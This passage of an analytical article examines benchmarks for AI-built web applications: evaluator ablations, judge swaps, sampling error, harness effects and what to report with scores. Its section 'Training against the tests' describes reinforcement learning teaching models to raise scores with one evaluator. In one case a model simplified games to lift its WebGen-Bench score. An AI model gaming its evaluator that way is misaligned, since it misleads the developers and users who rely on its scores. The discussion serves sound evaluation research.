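All three parts seem essential, because without any one of them the evaluator does little better than a judge that fails everything, or even worse. The reasons differ, though. Without the agent, it recognised only 13% of the good artifacts. Without the reference, it recognised 89% of them but was far too lenient, and only 46% of the artifacts it passed were good. (The paper's columns for these two measures appear to be the wrong way round, and these figures assume that they are.)

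The result without the agent may overstate how much testing interactions helps. MiniAppEval gives high dynamic scores only for interactions it has tried, so a version that can't try any has to give nearly every artifact a failing score, even if it analyzes the code well.

Cookie's parts made less difference, with one exception. Agreement was 61.6% for the complete procedure, 56.7% when the judge had only the source code and one screenshot, and 53.8% when it had only the source code. The exploration with video therefore added about 5 points over the much cheaper screenshot method. Skipping the first impression reduced agreement to 57.8%.

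Delayed scoring was the exception. Agreement fell to 40.6% when Cookie gave scores after each step instead of waiting until the end. This supports Yang and colleagues' case for delaying judgment, but agreement this low suggests another problem as well, such as Cookie giving far more or far fewer ties than people did.

On ArtifactsBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with experts fell from 91.0% to 79.1% without the screenshots, and to 74.9% without the tested model's answer, which includes the code. WebDevJudge also found that the code mattered more than the screenshot, which made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels on 69.6% of pairs without the screenshot and 70.3% with it. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues had already removed blank and broken pages, which are the easiest faults to see in a screenshot.

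### Replacing the judge

Liu and colleagues also checked whether WebCraftBench's ranking depended on its judge. They kept the same applications and exploration records but replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model from another company. Of the 136 pairs of models, 130 stayed in the same order, and no model moved by more than two places. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked sixth when it was the judge and seventh when Gemini was, so there is little sign that it favoured its own applications.

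Switching the judge from Claude to Gemini changed the models' scores much more than their ranking. The average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7, and the gap between the best and worst models for aesthetics widened from 26.8 points to 44.2. If a company required an average usability score of 70, 12 of the 17 models would qualify with Gemini as the judge and none would with Claude.

Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by standardising each judge's scores before combining them. This works for rankings, but it makes a model's final score depend on which other models are in the comparison. A fixed pass mark, like MiniAppBench's 0.8, doesn't adjust for differences between judges, which is why the benchmark's pass rates change so much with the judge.

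Even a new version of the same judge can change the scores. When ArtifactsBench replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the final release, DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 51.6 to 47.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 55.8 to 57.3, although the order of the models stayed the same.

Claude had explored all the applications, and in the replacement test Gemini worked only from Claude's records. If Claude had missed a broken feature, Gemini would probably have missed it too.

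### The polished game that crashed

In the 50 WebCraftBench pairs with the largest gaps, the evaluator and the voters disagreed only once, on a request for a Sudoku game. One application looked polished but crashed when the user entered the game, while the other looked sparse but worked. The evaluator preferred the working game. The voter preferred the polished one, and the annotators' review did not change that preference.

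The agreement figure counts this as a mistake by the evaluator, although the evaluator was right for somebody who wants to play Sudoku. The voter may never have started the game, or may have thought a crash would be easier to fix than an ugly design, but the vote doesn't record the reason.

Whether an evaluator should match votes depends on what its score is for. If a company wants to predict how its model will do on Code Arena, it needs an evaluator that likes what voters like, including pages that look better than they work. If the company wants to know whether customers can use the result, votes are the wrong standard. An evaluator that matched them perfectly would miss the security holes and rare faults that voters miss.

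In Liu and colleagues' data, aesthetics and usability had a correlation of 0.85 across the 17 models but only 0.36 across single applications. A model that makes attractive pages therefore tends to make usable ones, but the look of a particular page is a much weaker predictor of whether it works.

It makes more sense to check function and taste separately. To check function, people need enough time and clear instructions to test the application properly, as the experts had for WebDevJudge. Blind votes are better for taste, because people given a checklist would judge by its criteria instead of their own preferences.

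When an automatic evaluator disagrees with people, it may have found something they missed, or it may have failed to operate the page. WebCraftBench's evaluator disagreed with only 29 of the 197 votes, so somebody could open both applications in each of those pairs and check whether the evaluator or the voter was right.

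## Comparing models' scores: sampling error, coding harness and the age of results

A model's score depends partly on luck, even when the evaluator is perfectly accurate. In the first MiniAppBench table, from early 2026, GPT-5.2 passed 45.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 41.1%. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a different gap and might have put Claude ahead.

### How large is the margin of error?

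For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 45% pass rate on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.4 percentage points, calculated as 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 500).

| Tasks | A suite of this size | Margin at a 45% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Asuka-Bench | 13.8 points |
| 101 | WebGen-Bench | 9.7 points |
| 369 | WebCraftBench | 5.1 points |
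| 500 | MiniAppBench | 4.4 points |

The gap between two models' scores has a wider margin of error than either score, because chance affects both. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.3 points, with a margin of error of 6.1 points, so the totals alone don't show which model was better.

Both models attempted the same tasks, however, so a task-by-task comparison can measure the gap more precisely. Tasks that both passed or both failed give no evidence about which model is better. If the models got different results on d of the n tasks, the margin of error for the gap is about 1.96 × √d / n. The table shows three ways in which GPT-5.2 could have passed 21 more of 500 tasks than Claude, a gap of 4.2 points.

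| Only GPT-5.2 passed | Only Claude passed | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 20 | 3.1 points |
| 81 | 60 | 4.7 points |
| 133 | 112 | 6.1 points |

In the first case, GPT-5.2 is clearly ahead. We would expect the last case if the two models' results on each task were independent. The published table doesn't show which case is closest to the truth.

The table also doesn't seem to cover all 500 tasks for every model. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-5.2's pass rate on the 32 lifestyle tasks as 82.35%. No whole number out of 32 gives that figure, but 14 out of 17 does. Claude's percentages by domain and by difficulty both fit 144 passes in 349 tasks (own calculation). The true margins of error are therefore probably wider. The table is still good evidence that GPT-5.2 and Claude were far ahead of GLM-4.7, which scored 18.3%. All three models are now old.

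### Why 647 test cases are not 647 trials

WebGen-Bench's 647 test cases cover 101 websites, and one fault can fail every test on a site. The margin of error for a score of 45% is therefore probably wider than the 3.8 points it would be if the test cases were independent. In one set of results in *WebViSE*, ten test cases failed because a website didn't start. A site has up to 11 test cases, so a single broken site could have caused all ten.

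A standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the average number of test cases per site (6.4) and r is the correlation between results on the same site. If r is 0.3, the margin is 6.2 points. If r is 1, every site passes or fails as a whole, and the margin is 9.7 points, the same as for 101 tasks. A team with the full results can estimate the margin directly by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole sites.

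The same caution applies to human votes. *WebViSE* collects design techniques from existing websites and adds suitable ones to a model's instructions. For each of seven models, people compared 50 pairs of pages, with one page in each pair made with this help and one without. The pages made with help won by 12 to 34 percentage points. With 50 votes and no ties, the margin of error on the lead is about 28 points, so the smallest lead could easily be chance. All seven results favour the pages made with help, which is stronger evidence than most of the results provide separately.

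### The same models in two harnesses

A margin of error accounts only for the chance involved in which tasks are in the suite. The coding harness can change scores by more than that, and adding tasks doesn't remove its effect.

For Cookie-Bench, Yang and colleagues gave 13 models the same queries in two settings. In one, each model worked as an agent on a React project, with file tools, build commands, web search and image generation. In the other, it wrote a single HTML file in one reply, without tools. These are some of the total scores, out of 100.

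| Model | React with an agent harness | Single HTML file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 78.9 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8 | 78.6 | +0.8 |
| Mimo-V2-Pro | 76.3 | 73.9 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9 | 72.6 | +4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 73.5 | +8.6 |

Mimo-V2-Pro scores 11.4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in React, but only 0.4 points higher with a single file. That is a reason to prefer it for a React project, but there is little reason to prefer it for quick, self-contained pages.

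The experiment can't show whether the tools or React caused the changes, because both differed between the settings. Syntax errors were part of Gemini's problem. Google's models made 35 of the 37 that stopped React projects from running, usually by mishandling backslashes. Even if all 35 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, they would explain less than 3 of its 8.6 points (own calculation).

With more tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.1 points higher in React, but the full run cost $803 instead of $315.

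Most of the failures to install or start an application had nothing to do with the models. For single-file applications, all 856 failures were timeouts in the testing software. For React applications, 79% came from problems such as two applications trying to use the same network port. A benchmark should rerun such cases or report them separately, because they can lower one model's score more than another's.

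The amount of reasoning a model does is also part of the set-up. GPT-5.6-Sol, run in Codex at a very high effort setting, had the best appearance score of 17 models on WebCraftBench. *WebViSE* lists a "Standard" version of the same model, which had the lowest appearance score of seven models on Cookie-Bench. The tasks and judges also differed, so effort may explain only part of the contrast.

### What a total hides

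A different model leads on each of WebCraftBench's three main scores. The table shows the ranks of four of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Appearance | Usability | Meeting requirements | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The overall score weights the three equally. If meeting requirements counted for half and the others for a quarter each, GPT-5.6-Sol would fall from second place to sixth (own calculation). Either set of weights can be reasonable, since a company that builds internal tools probably cares less about appearance than one that builds advertising pages.

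Ranks can also make small differences look important. Kimi K3 met 96.9% of the functional criteria and GPT-5.6-Sol met 95.4%. Their appearance scores differed much more, at 47.7 and 59.1, and that difference would matter more to most buyers.

Partial credit can hide changes as well. With the design help from *WebViSE*, Kimi K3's score on WebGen-Bench rose from 55.3% to 55.4%, but its full successes fell from 239 to 219. The model had more partial successes and fewer failures, which is an improvement only if half-working features are useful.

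### When somebody changes the evaluator

Researchers often run an existing benchmark with newer models as the agent and judge because the original models are outdated or expensive. *WebViSE* did this with MiniAppBench. It rightly dropped the pass mark of 0.8, which Zhang and colleagues had set for a different judge, but this means its results can't be compared with the old pass rates.

Average scores and pass rates can give very different impressions of how far apart two models are. In *WebWorld*, Wu and colleagues averaged the three MiniAppBench scores over the 100 tasks with public references. Claude Opus 4.5 got 82.7 out of 100 and GLM-4.7 got 81.3, a gap of 1.4 points. In the original MiniAppBench table, their pass rates were 41.1% and 18.3%, a gap of about 23 points.

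The tasks and test conditions weren't identical, but the change of measure probably explains much of the difference. An application with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 averages 85 out of 100 but fails because its lowest score is below 0.8. A model that produced only such applications would average 85 with a pass rate of zero.

WebGen-Bench scores are also hard to compare across papers, even though the test cases stay the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 61.7% at its first attempt in Luo and colleagues' study of repair agents, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, list a model of that name at 51.3%. They also list GPT-5.5 at 59.3%, while *WebViSE* reports only 46.3% for the newer GPT-5.6-Sol. The lower GPT score is more likely due to a different harness, effort setting or evaluator than to OpenAI's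 models becoming much worse at building websites, so a fair comparison needs both models in the same run.

### Training against the tests

A benchmark's evaluator can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, an automatic procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This can teach useful skills, but it can also teach habits that only raise the model's score with that particular evaluator.

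Tsai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, with rewards for pages that built, looked good and passed interaction tests. Its score on ordinary pages in their own benchmark, WebUIProof, rose from 26.1% to 41.8%. Rewards based on screenshots alone had raised it to 38.8%.

Most of the improvement came from more pages building successfully. Build failures fell from 56.3% to 36.1%, which would account for about 12 of the 15.7 points even if the working pages were no better than before (own calculation). This is useful progress, but the interactions improved much less than the total suggests. The training requests came from WebGen-Bench, which also supplied some of the ideas for WebUIProof's tasks, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of request.

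A second suite with different tasks is a better test. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 640 requests, mostly for games, that they adapted from Reddit posts. An agent played each game for up to eight turns, and a judge model scored the result. The team then lowered the reward for games that looked worse than a reference version by GPT-5.5, and gave more of the credit to code that ran during successful actions.

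| Training | WebGen-Bench | Games: appearance | Games: function | Games: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Rewards from playing | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| With the GPT-5.5 reference added | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
| With credit for successful code added | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 |

(The games are from Cookie-Bench.) In the second row, the WebGen-Bench score rose by 3.4 points while the games became much uglier, because the model had learned to simplify them. A team that looked only at WebGen-Bench would have considered this version an improvement.

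The final gain of 8.1 points on WebGen-Bench is good evidence of transfer from games to ordinary websites, because the two are quite different and the suite uses fixed test cases. It doesn't prove that people would find the websites better. An agent operates the pages in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to make pages that are easy for agents to use. The share of successful actions during play rose from 48.0% to 67.4%, which could reflect better games, clearer controls for the agent, or both. A blind vote would help to show whether people also find the pages better.

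The size of a reported gain also depends on the baseline. Wu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on repaired web pages and report that it scored 85.5 on MiniAppBench's public tasks, 14.9 points above the 70.6 scored by a version trained on unrepaired pages. The gain is 9.0 points over Qwen3.5-27B, apparently the model they started from, which scored 76.5. They checked that no test prompts from their main benchmark, HTMLBench, had entered the training data, which makes their result on that benchmark more trustworthy.

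### Which suites still have room?

The table gives recent scores on suites that still get results for new models. It leaves out models that the papers' authors trained themselves and results obtained with added design help.

| Suite and measure | Date in 2026 | Lowest to highest | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie-Bench, 844 websites, total | October | 87.1 to 94.9 | Claude Opus 5 |
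| MiniAppBench, intention | October | 93.3 to 95.9 | Claude Opus 5 |
| MiniAppBench, dynamic | October | 68.9 to 78.2 | Claude Opus 5 |
| WebCraftBench, functional criteria | September | 87.2 to 97.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| WebCraftBench, usability | September | 52.3 to 69.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
| WebCraftBench, appearance | September | 32.3 to 59.1 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
| Cookie-Bench, 156 games, total | November | 47.4 to 76.7 | GPT-5.5 |
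| WebGen-Bench | November | 37.6 to 59.3 | GPT-5.5 |
| HTMLBench | August | 41.7 to 49.8 | Kimi K2.6 |

Scores on Cookie-Bench's websites, MiniAppBench's intention measure and WebCraftBench's functional criteria are close to their maximum. Weak models still stand out, but the scores hardly separate the best ones. The 844 websites and 156 games add up to Cookie-Bench's 1,000 queries, so *WebViSE* apparently left out the games, where scores are much lower. Models have nearly solved only the websites, the easier part of Cookie-Bench.

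If an evaluator wrongly fails some working pages, even a perfect model can't score 100, so a low score doesn't always mean that models have room to improve. On WebGen-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 76.2% after repairs, but nobody has established the highest possible score. HTMLBench's scores fall in a narrow range across 22 models of very different sizes, which adds to the doubts about its tests.

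None of these results includes Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon, which were among the leaders on Vibe Code Bench in December. Someone choosing between current models would therefore have to run these suites again. For MiniAppBench, a team can upload finished pages for the 400 tasks with hidden references. Under the leaderboard's rules, the maintainers can ask for access to the model to reproduce the results. This is a sensible precaution, since a team could otherwise upload the best of many attempts.

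### What to publish with a score

- the exact model, its effort setting and the date of the run
- the coding harness, including the tools and the number of attempts
- the tasks used, with the number that each model completed
- how timeouts, build failures and partial successes affected the score
- the models that operated and judged the applications, and any pass mark
- the separate scores and the weights behind the total
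- a margin of error that groups all tests of the same application, with task-by-task results for paired comparisons
- any training on the suite's tasks or with a similar evaluator, with results on a second suite
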